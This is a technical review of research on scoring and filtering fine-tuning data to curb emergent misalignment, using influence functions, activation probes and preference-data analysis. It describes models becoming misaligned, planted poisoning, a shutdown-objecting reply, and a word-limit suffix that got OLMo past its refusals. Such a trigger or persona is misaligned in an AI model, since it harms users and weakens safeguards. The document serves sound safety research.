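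To measure emergent misalignment, the researchers asked each trained model 44 questions, ten times each. Some questions are about opinions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Others describe an emergency, such as a pan of burning oil. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, graded each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted answers graded below 3 as misaligned. Qwen's grades correlated at about 0.9 with grades from GPT-4.1-mini.

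Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned. After training on any of the three datasets, more than 40% were misaligned. OLMo gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and emergencies, which are also the closest to the training data. Some of the misaligned answers are therefore bad advice on new subjects, which is less surprising than answers that express a desire to rule the world.

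The researchers trained 12 models on each filtered dataset, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orders. Most of the filtering experiments described so far had one run per condition, so chance affects these results much less.

### What an influence score estimates

The influence score of a training example m estimates how much a behaviour would change if the example counted slightly more in training:

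influence of m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(m)

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, ∇φ is its gradient, and ∇ℓ(m) is the gradient of the model's loss on example m. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the same kind of curvature matrix as in the learning-rate calculation.

The formula follows from the fact that the gradients from all the examples sum to zero at the end of training. If example m gets a small extra weight ε, it adds a gradient of ε∇ℓ(m), and the parameters shift by some amount δ. They stop moving when the gradient of the whole dataset, now about Hδ, cancels the added gradient. This gives δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(m). The behaviour changes by about ∇φ·δ, and dividing by ε gives the influence.

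Without H, the formula would be the simple one-step estimate from the beginning of this report. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 10 along the second. If ∇φ is (1, 2), example A pushes the parameters along (1, 0), and example B pushes them along (0, 1), then the one-step estimate gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. Including H divides these scores by the curvature, so A still scores 1 but B scores only 0.2, because moving the second parameter raises the loss on the rest of the training data much faster.

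Paulo and colleagues had to construct φ because models don't compute misalignment. They took the misaligned model's ten answers to each test question and subtracted the average grade from each answer's grade. If there were only two answers, graded 1 and 7, the average would be 4, and the answers would count equally, the first toward misalignment and the second against it. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

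H has an entry for every pair of parameters, far too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to compute influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. For each layer, it stores one matrix that describes how the layer's inputs vary together and another that describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, these two matrices have 32 million entries, while the layer's full curvature matrix has about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. EK-FAC then uses measured gradients to correct the curvature along each of the approximation's main directions. It also adds a small constant, called damping, so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous scores.

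Gradient cosine similarity is a faster alternative that leaves out H. It measures only the angle between −∇ℓ(m) and ∇φ, so an example can't get a high score just by having a large gradient.

There are good reasons to doubt both scores. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate this assumption. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the software library that Paulo's team used, tested several methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2 by retraining it 400 times. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of only 0.26, while a method that works backwards through the entire training run scored 0.98.

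### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

For the harmfulness score, Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, the classifier that did best at finding unsafe examples in DATE-LM. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 87,000 examples covering 13 kinds of risk. It predicts whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Because WildGuard classified all the bad advice as unsafe, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label. Rao and colleagues had not designed the probability for this use.

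These are the approximate results for OLMo and the career advice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| Random fifth | Almost no change |
| Most influential fifth (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| Least influential fifth (EK-FAC) | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth (WildGuard) | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth (WildGuard) | 47% |

Removing one end of the ranking instead of the other changed the rate by nearly 15 points with the influence score and by about two points with WildGuard. The influence score also did better on the other two datasets, and gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC. Ranking the examples by their length or by the model's error on them predicted very little. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results.

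The filter was a weak safety measure, however. Even after it removed the worst fifth of the data according to the better score, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Filtering can't do much for a dataset in which every example is bad. The rise to almost 55% is more worrying in practice, because a developer who removed the mildest examples, perhaps as low-quality data, would make the model worse.

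The comparison also gives the influence score an advantage. Paulo and colleagues computed it from the misaligned model's answers to the test questions, graded by the same judge that later measured the results. WildGuard used only the text of the advice. The researchers partly addressed this by computing influence from 22 of the 44 questions, which gave very similar results on the full set. Scores based on one type of question also worked for the other types. But the researchers used the same judge throughout, so any quirks in its grading would affect both the scores and the test.

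### Training on small parts of the data

Removing either end of the ranking leaves two datasets that share most of their examples, which limits how much the models can differ. The researchers therefore also trained models on small subsets. Training on 1% of the data (59 examples) for a single pass had little effect. With 5%, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples they chose, and even a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the full dataset.

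Training on only the most influential 1% of examples (59 examples), repeated to match the full number of training steps, produced most of the full dataset's effect. Training on the least influential 1% in the same way barely raised the rate. A developer who finds 59 bad examples in a fine-tuning set therefore can't assume that they are too few to matter, although the 59 in this experiment weren't mixed with good examples that could counteract their effect.

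Paulo and colleagues also divided the influence ranking into ten equal bands and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate for the most influential band was about 20 points higher than for a random tenth of the data, and the rate for the least influential band was about 20 points lower. The rate generally fell as influence decreased, though not at every step. WildGuard's ranking produced a similar but mostly weaker trend, so its scores contain information about the training effect, even though removing a fifth of the data hardly showed this.

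The examples differ partly in how well they teach the bad advice itself. A model trained on all the career data gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, compared with slightly below 80% for a model trained on only the least influential fifth. Some low-influence examples may therefore cause less misalignment because the model learns less from them overall.

### Mixing good and bad advice

WildGuard was trained to tell harmful text from harmless text, so a dataset of only bad advice is an unusual test for it. The researchers therefore also trained OLMo on equal parts good and bad advice and scored that data. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC.

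Despite this, EK-FAC filtered the data at least as well. Paulo and colleagues first write that WildGuard could change the misalignment rate "as well as EK-FAC", but later that EK-FAC filtered better. According to the figure caption, removing the top fifth of examples by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than removing the top fifth by WildGuard. The evidence therefore supports a small advantage for EK-FAC, much smaller than on purely bad advice.

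This is possible because AUC doesn't depend on how the bad examples are ranked relative to each other. All of WildGuard's top fifth was bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. Removing the top fifth would leave data that is 37.5% bad advice with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC, but EK-FAC removed more of the examples that mattered.

Removing half of the data would probably have changed the result. WildGuard would then have removed nearly all the bad advice, while EK-FAC would have left much of it and removed good advice instead. For a developer who can remove everything harmful, the classifier with the better label accuracy is the better choice. An influence score is more useful when the developer can remove only part of the harmful data, or when the data looks harmless.

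EK-FAC's small advantage is consistent with the DATE-LM results. Because each condition had 12 runs, it is stronger evidence that the most accurate labels don't necessarily make the best filter.

Gradients can also pick out training examples that have no obvious connection to the behaviour. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The insecure code's gradients matched those of the harmful answers more closely, with an AUC of 0.604 for a misaligned Qwen model and 0.865 for a misaligned Mistral model. The Qwen figure is not far above chance, so a filter based on that model's gradients would remove a lot of secure code.

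### Scores from other models

Paulo and colleagues' method of computing influence requires a model that has already become misaligned. A developer who wants to screen data before training the target model therefore has to use scores from another model, ideally a smaller one. This works only if the same examples influence different models.

The researchers fine-tuned ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned. The researchers then filtered the training data using each model's own gradient similarity scores. Removing the most influential fifth of the data always gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential fifth. For most models, the difference was larger than with WildGuard.

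The models agreed much less about which examples were the most influential. Spearman correlations between two models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on the automotive data, and some were negative on the career and education data. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the disagreement.

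The disagreement affected the results of retraining. Scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B helped filter OLMo's data, but OLMo's own scores were generally better at both raising and lowering its misalignment rate. The same was true when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was the target model. Scores from a model in the target's family had no clear advantage over those from other families, and some of the best scores from another model came from a different family.

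Within the Qwen 2.5 family, each model's scores transferred best to a neighbouring size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores worked best on the 3-billion model, the 3-billion model's on the 7-billion, the 7-billion model's on the 3-billion, and the 14-billion model's on the 7-billion. Even then, the 14-billion model's scores produced only about half the effect of the 7-billion model's own. Transfer in one direction didn't guarantee transfer in the other. Using a larger scorer did not reliably help, so a developer can't fix poor transfer just by spending more on the proxy.

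In other experiments, influence rankings agreed only partly between models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. It ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence and compared the top 1,600 for each of four models. The OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters shared 41.5% of these examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But some examples at the bottom of one Gemma model's ranking were at the top of the other models' rankings, so filtering such a model's data with another model's scores could have the opposite of the intended effect.

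Luo and colleagues also found that deleting influential examples had weak and unstable effects, and often worked no better than deleting random ones. Replacing the answers in those examples with refusals worked much better. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model originally declined 35% of unanswerable questions, compared with 49% after they rewrote the examples identified as weakening this behaviour and 39% after they rewrote random examples. This model's rankings were also useful for choosing which answers to rewrite in the training data for the three larger models. Removal had a clearer effect in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they removed 20% of a dataset with a single fault, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted at most 5% of an ordinary mixture of data.

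Reddy and colleagues report a more successful transfer. They used gradients to choose 20% of Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 ordinary fine-tuning examples, to remove, and trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on the rest. This reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and worked better than filtering with a language model as judge. All three families trained on the same filtered data, so at least two of them benefited from another model's gradients. But in a separate test on mathematics, shrinking the scoring model made the scores too poor to use, and they saved computation by using only the last four blocks of layers instead.

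A small proxy may also respond to different features of the text than a large model does. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. If this pattern holds generally, small models' scores could miss examples that affect a large model through their meaning. However, these two models differ in size far more than the models in any of the bad-advice experiments.

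A small model could instead learn to predict the target model's scores. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a compact encoder to reproduce a larger model's influence rankings, and it processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable proxy. This method doesn't rely on the small model's gradients, but it still requires computing the larger model's scores for the encoder's training examples.

### What makes an example influential

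Paulo and colleagues tried to explain the influence scores by having a language model grade each example for wrongness, potential for harm, overconfidence, subtlety and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did.

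The paper's examples illustrate the pattern. One of the most influential answers tells a mobile developer who wants to move into scientific research to wait for NASA to invite them to join as a lead scientist. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but not absurd.

Wrongness alone is an unlikely explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The opposite would be expected if obvious errors were the main cause. However, that experiment compared whole datasets and used GPT-4o.

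The wording may matter too. Of the ten highly influential career answers in the paper, six advise the user to do something "only", "solely" or "exclusively", and none of the ten least influential answers do. Twenty examples are far too few to settle the question, but researchers could easily test it by rewriting the influential answers in more cautious language, keeping the bad advice, and retraining. If misalignment fell, the model would have been learning partly from the tone of the advice, which a classifier trained to detect harmful content may largely ignore.

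## Activation probes that score fine-tuning data

Paulo and colleagues needed gradients and a model that had already become misaligned to compute their influence scores. A probe on a model's activations can avoid both requirements, because it takes only a forward pass for each example and a developer can run it before any fine-tuning.

### Persona vectors and projection difference

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced these vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They found them by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality,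 and adding or subtracting them could cause or reverse the change.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes the extraction step by step for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers collect pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic answers, and GPT-4.1-mini rates every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. They keep a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores less. They then run the model over each answer and average its activations across all the tokens at one layer. If Pᵢ and Nᵢ are these averages for the two answers in pair i, and there are n pairs, the persona vector is

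v = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Averaging over many questions removes most of the effect of any single question, but not other consistent differences between the two sets of answers. If the altruistic answers are also longer or warmer, the vector will point partly toward length or warmth.

The simplest way to score a training example is to average the model's activations over it and take the dot product with v. However, a model that already writes sycophantic answers won't learn much from another one. Projection difference, which also comes from *Persona Vectors*, therefore compares the training answer y to a request x with the model's own answer y′:

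projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) is the average activation over the answer. Suppose two training answers have sycophancy projections of 3.0 and 2.0, and the model's own answers to the same requests have projections of 2.9 and 0.5. The plain probe ranks the first example higher, but the projection differences are 0.1 and 1.5, so the second example should change the model much more.

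*Where is the Mind?* also suggests why one direction could predict broad changes in behaviour. Shifting a model along an "evil" direction may fit a dataset of insecure code more efficiently than learning to write insecure code specifically. An adapter can make this shift by adding the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text is about.

### How a probe approximates an influence score

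In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive both scores from the influence function in the previous section. They first replace φ, the measure of behaviour, with the activation of a trait vector v on a test answer t, so that φ = v·a(t). They call the resulting score Concept Influence.

Let Jₜ be the Jacobian for the test answer, the matrix of how each activation changes with each parameter, and let Jₘ be the same matrix for training example m. Let g be the gradient of the loss on m with respect to its activations. For the parameters that feed into the chosen layer, the chain rule gives ∇φ = Jₜᵀv and ∇ℓ(m) = Jₘᵀg. Substituting these into the influence function gives the first row of the table, and each later row simplifies the one above it. The table's times are for scoring 1,000 examples.

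| Score | Formula | What this step gives up | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Influence | −vᵀJₜH⁻¹Jₘᵀg | – | 1,170 s |
| Without curvature | −vᵀJₜJₘᵀg | The Hessian | – |
| Without parameters | −v·g | The Jacobians | – |
| Projection difference | v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | The exact gradient | 142 s |
| Plain probe | v·a(x, y) | The model's own answer | 57 s |

Kowal and colleagues first treat the Hessian H as the identity matrix. The score then ignores how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. This omission can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two-parameter model in the previous section.

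They next treat JₜJₘᵀ as the identity matrix too. This product describes how a training step on m would move the activations on the test answer. Without it, the formula no longer depends on the test answer. This amounts to assuming that a training step that moves the activations on a mathematics problem would move them equally on a question about revenge.

The third simplification is the least formal. Training moves activations against the gradient, so −g is the direction that makes the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues reason that this direction should roughly lead from the activations for the model's own answer to those for the training answer. They omit the minus sign from these formulas, but without it the score would have the wrong sign. This approximation gives projection difference. Dropping the model's own answer leaves the plain probe, which they call Vector Filter.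 It saves the time spent generating an answer to every request but no longer corrects for what the model already does.

None of these simplifications comes with a bound on its error, so the derivation gives a reason a probe might work but doesn't prove that it will. The probe is much faster, however. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. At these rates, scoring a million examples would take about 16 hours with the plain probe and 13 days with influence functions.

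### Filtering planted errors and ordinary conversations

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four fine-tuning datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half of the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained a fault, such as a conspiracy theory or a security hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, removed either the highest- or the lowest-ranked examples in each ranking, and retrained. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the retrained models were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

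Concept Influence filtered the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The faster scores also beat influence functions at reducing the evil trait in Qwen when the data was medical advice or opinions, which resemble the test questions. On the mathematics data, the plain probe sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient methods. These results would be expected from dropping the Jacobians, because a wrong sum has no obvious connection to evil, and only the gradients reflect how learning it affects other answers.

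Projection difference worked best for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinion and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting the model's own answer helped. As in the bad-advice experiments, training on a small part of the data could do more damage than training on all of it. The full code data gave an evil score of about 1, while a subset chosen by influence gave about 10.

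The researchers also tried the scores on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. They used the English part to train Qwen2-7B, a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions well:

| Training data | Instruction following | Evil score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% by the plain probe | 67 | 0.8 |

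The plain probe, which takes the least computation, gave the best result of all the methods. It avoided most of the rise in the evil score, though that rise was less than two points out of 100. The model needed only 5% of the data to learn to follow instructions as well as before, so the developer could be very selective. A filter could not help as much if the model needed most of the data.

A probe can also be used to look for ordinary examples that weaken a model's refusals. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) first found the layer that most affected refusals by slightly strengthening or weakening each layer and counting refusals. They then scored each example by how much closer its activations at that layer were to those for harmful answers than to those for refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 complied with 3.5% of harmful requests on the HarmBench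 test. This rose to 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions, and to 39% after training on the 1,000 highest-scored examples instead.

Gradient methods did worse in most of these comparisons, but one of them, GradSafe, found more damaging examples for Llama 3 in two of the 18. The benefit of removing the flagged examples was smaller than the damage from training only on them. When the researchers filtered coding, medical and mathematics data, compliance with harmful requests was at most six percentage points lower than with random filtering, and in one case it didn't change.

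### Harmful compliance after preference training

Each example in these datasets contains one answer. In the Goodfire experiment mentioned earlier, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri adapted the method to preference data, which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. They studied a fault that appeared when the developers of OLMo 2 7B used DPO on such pairs. Before DPO, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

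To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests with added instructions of this kind. They kept the 150 requests that only the DPO model complied with, and only when the extra instruction was present. For each one, they ran the earlier model over both models' answers and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. They averaged these differences to get the probe.

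They also subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. This is close to projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own answer.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or crude request, such as a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the rejected answer refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer was the refusal. The OLMo developers had used GPT-4o to grade the candidate answers and accepted whichever scored highest, so GPT-4o had often scored compliance above refusal.

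Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers to 120 test prompts by 63%. Swapping the two answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened the model's performance in mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe did better than GPT-5-mini, which rated the toxicity of each answer, and better than a version of LESS adapted to DPO. With the smallest number of pairs removed, both other methods did better than the probe. LESS used the same 150 requests as the probe, but GPT-5-mini received only a general instruction to rate toxicity. Asking GPT-5-mini to also check whether the answer followed details such as word limits didn't help.

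Scoring the dataset with the finished probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 requests, which required generating 100 answers from each of the two models to each of the 8,000 requests, both with and without the extra instructions, and having GPT-5-mini grade them. That is 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge processed when it scored the training data. A developer who starts with a good set of examples would avoid most of this expense.

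The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that contained an answer from any of four language models, which a variant of the probe had picked from the 20 that wrote the data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, far more than the other filters did. Mathematics results still didn't get noticeably worse.

### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

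Xiao and Aranguri needed a model that already had the fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such faults before DPO. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, much as Rathi and Radford did to label medical tokens. They grouped features that tended to be active together, and applied this method to Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the developers of OLMo.

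A feature counts as +1 in a pair if it appears only in the accepted answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged these values over each group of features. They also sorted the pairs by the subjects of their answers, ignoring which answer was accepted, and compared each subject's average with the average for the rest of the data. This removes general differences, such as accepted answers being longer. A high result means that the group of features is more strongly associated with accepted answers on that subject than in the rest of the data.

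To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO and measured how much each group of features changed in its answers. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual ones (R² = 0.9). In a second analysis, which looked for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, R² was only 0.58. These effects were harder to predict because these kinds of prompt often made up about 0.1% of the data.

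Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the research, gives only the higher figure. The researchers measured the predicted and actual changes with the same features, and they took the test prompts from Dolci itself. So the figure shows that the model learned to produce the features that the dataset rewarded, but not how often it will behave badly on other prompts.

The analysis revealed faults that a developer might not think to test for. Dolci contained preference pairs that rewarded going along with harmful requests presented as fiction, praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics, and writing vivid stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. After DPO, the model did all of these more often. It also included many more web links in answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links were invented.

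Finding the responsible data didn't always make the fault easy to remove. The researchers tried filtering the data, steering the activations during training, and reward shaping, which subtracts a feature's score from the training reward. In models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping restored refusals most consistently. Among the narrower faults, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement, even with the best method. After the researchers filtered the unwanted stories out of the preference data, the model still wrote some, perhaps because many more remained in the data from the previous training stage.

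In a separate test, they planted mentions of goblins in 5% of the answers, and the trained model mentioned goblins about half the time. Removing individual tokens worked well for goblin mentions, which depend on particular words, but less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. Similarly, Rosser and Lee found in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that probes removed most planted misalignment but did no better than random filtering on most ordinary behaviours.

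### High scores without the expected behaviour

A direction can identify a trait accurately in test examples but still give an unclear prediction about training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which studies how training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment, used eight persona vectors in Qwen3.6-27B to compare two kinds of text that teach false facts. All eight separated held-out examples of their traits perfectly, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two kinds of text for all seven facts tested. For three of the facts, the evil vector gave the opposite result to the sycophancy vector, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which trait they measured.

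Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested how a direction's activation on text relates to the effect of training on that text. They identified 23 sparse-autoencoder features that made a model give misaligned answers when strengthened. They then found the web documents that activated each feature most, many of which were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on a feature's documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But when they turned documents for three features into requests and answers, keeping the human-written content, training on the results caused almost no coherent misalignment.

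The same documents did cause misalignment when GPT-4o-mini used them as inspiration for new requests and answers. The activations had therefore identified relevant subject matter, but the effect also depended on how the examples presented it. Average activation alone could give the original document and the rewritten answer similar scores.

### Using one model's probe for another

In most of these experiments, the probe used activations from the same model that the researchers then trained. The methods save computation by using activations instead of gradients, but they still run the large model rather than a small proxy, so they suit fine-tuning sets better than whole pretraining corpora.

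No published experiment appears to have used a smaller model's persona vector to score fine-tuning data for a larger model and then retrained the larger model to see whether the trait changed. The closest comparison comes from Vetter and colleagues, who exchanged documents between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They used a feature from each model to choose documents, had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 training examples based on each selection, and trained both models on both sets. The table shows the share of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate tested:

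| Model trained | Documents chosen by 9B feature | Documents chosen by 27B feature | Random documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 10.4% | 4.0% |

Documents selected using the smaller model's feature had only a slight effect on the larger model, a difference of four or five answers out of 240 compared with random documents. But documents selected using the larger model's feature were more effective on the smaller model too. The two features represent different things, a persona that appears in jailbreaks and the rhetoric of mass movements, so that difference may have mattered more than model size. The experiment tested whether selected documents could cause misalignment, not whether removing them would prevent it.

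Small models have done better at choosing data for quality. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), probes on small language models rated answers on five aspects of quality. Training on the answers the probes rated highly worked about as well as training on those rated highly by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and both generally beat training on randomly chosen answers.

Rathi and Radford's medical filters also used probes on small models to choose pretraining text for larger ones. Those probes only had to detect a text's subject, which depends on the text alone. Projection difference also depends on what the target model would have written, and a small model's answer may be a poor substitute. A small model might already give the flattering answer that the larger model would have to learn, in which case the example would score near zero.

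A developer could avoid this problem by having the target model write the answers and a small model read them. The small model would supply only the trait vector and the activations. The target model would still have to answer every request, but the developer could reuse those answers to score the data for any number of traits.

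## Fine-tuning data whose effects filters miss

Probes can find the training pairs behind a particular fault, as Xiao and Aranguri showed for compliance with harmful requests. Rosser and Lee had much less success with the more ordinary habits a model shows after developers fine-tune it into an assistant.

### Seven habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B after midtraining, before its developers had fine-tuned it as an assistant. To save computation, they trained only an adapter, on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the developers' fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that differed before and after fine-tuning:

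- using bold text
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- leaning toward the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

The researchers then scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate the example's likely influence, ignoring the topic and looking for indirect signs such as deference or hedging. A probe compared the example's activations with those for answers that showed the behaviour strongly or not at all. Another activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on the example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour. EK-FAC estimated influence from gradients. For each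 method, the researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with random removal.

Only refusal clearly fell more with filtering than with random removal, and it fell most with the probe and the language-model judge. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had mostly failed to produce an assistant, and its model scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour too.

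The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so a filter that removes 10% of the data could easily have removed them all, but the filtered models used such phrases as often as before. The researchers also deleted the bold markers from the training text, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions, so they could have missed a small advantage of filtering over random removal, but probably not one as large as they saw for refusal.

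### A test with planted bad advice

To check that their scoring methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained:

| Examples removed | Bad advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.9% |
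| Top half by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Top half by activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Top half by probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Top half by language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| All of the bad advice | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge did best and the probe came second. This fits the earlier comparison of WildGuard and EK-FAC on mixed advice. With such data, accurate labels should matter most if the developer can remove everything harmful. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. EK-FAC may have missed the more damaging examples, or the difference may be due to chance, since Rosser and Lee don't report repeated runs.

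The methods therefore work on a fault that comes from an identifiable part of the data. Their failure on most of the seven habits probably has more to do with how a model acquires them.

### Why removing examples changed so little

Filtering may fail to remove a habit because the habit comes from many weak examples. If all 25,000 examples push the model toward a habit equally, no ranking can beat a random one, and removing any 10% of them removes 10% of the push. If a few thousand examples are enough to establish the habit, removing 10% may change nothing. When Rosser and Lee used the judge to remove more and more of the examples that encourage presenting both sides, the habit declined only as fast as with random removal.

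The model may also have learned the habits earlier. OLMo's midtraining data included reasoning and instruction data, some of it from a collection that its developers reused for fine-tuning. The midtrained model often strayed from the question, and only 14.5% of its outputs were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% after the adapter was trained. The gap between the two models shrank for every behaviour, and disappeared for some, when the researchers counted only usable answers or started the model's reasoning with "Okay,", so part of the apparent change in habits came from the trained model answering the question more often.

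A third explanation is that fine-tuning moves the model into the role of an assistant, and the other habits come with the role. Rosser and Lee found that training only on coding problems also produced a liberal lean and a tendency to present both sides, although coding problems rarely involve politics. Refusal did not increase after this training, but it came back when they added to the coding data the quarter of examples that scored highest for refusal. This suggests the model learns refusal from particular examples, which would explain why filtering worked. "Your feelings are valid" fits less well, because the model seemed to learn it during fine-tuning but the filters did not remove it.

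One reader objected that the title, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, was misleading, and the researchers agreed that their result is not evidence about pretraining. Another pointed out that OLMo's midtraining data closely resembles its fine-tuning data. The researchers replied that they had repeated some experiments on the model from before midtraining for this reason. Filtering worked somewhat better there, particularly when the target behavior was validating feelings, but still less well than they expected.

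A third reader suggested that the features that evoke a persona are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret, citing experiments on "phantom transfer". In these, a preference, such as one for Catholicism, persists after the removal of every example that seems connected to it. The researchers thought the cause was more likely subtle meaning, and that an expert on Catholicism might see a slight bias in every document. If they are right, a scorer that detects subtler meaning could find the data.

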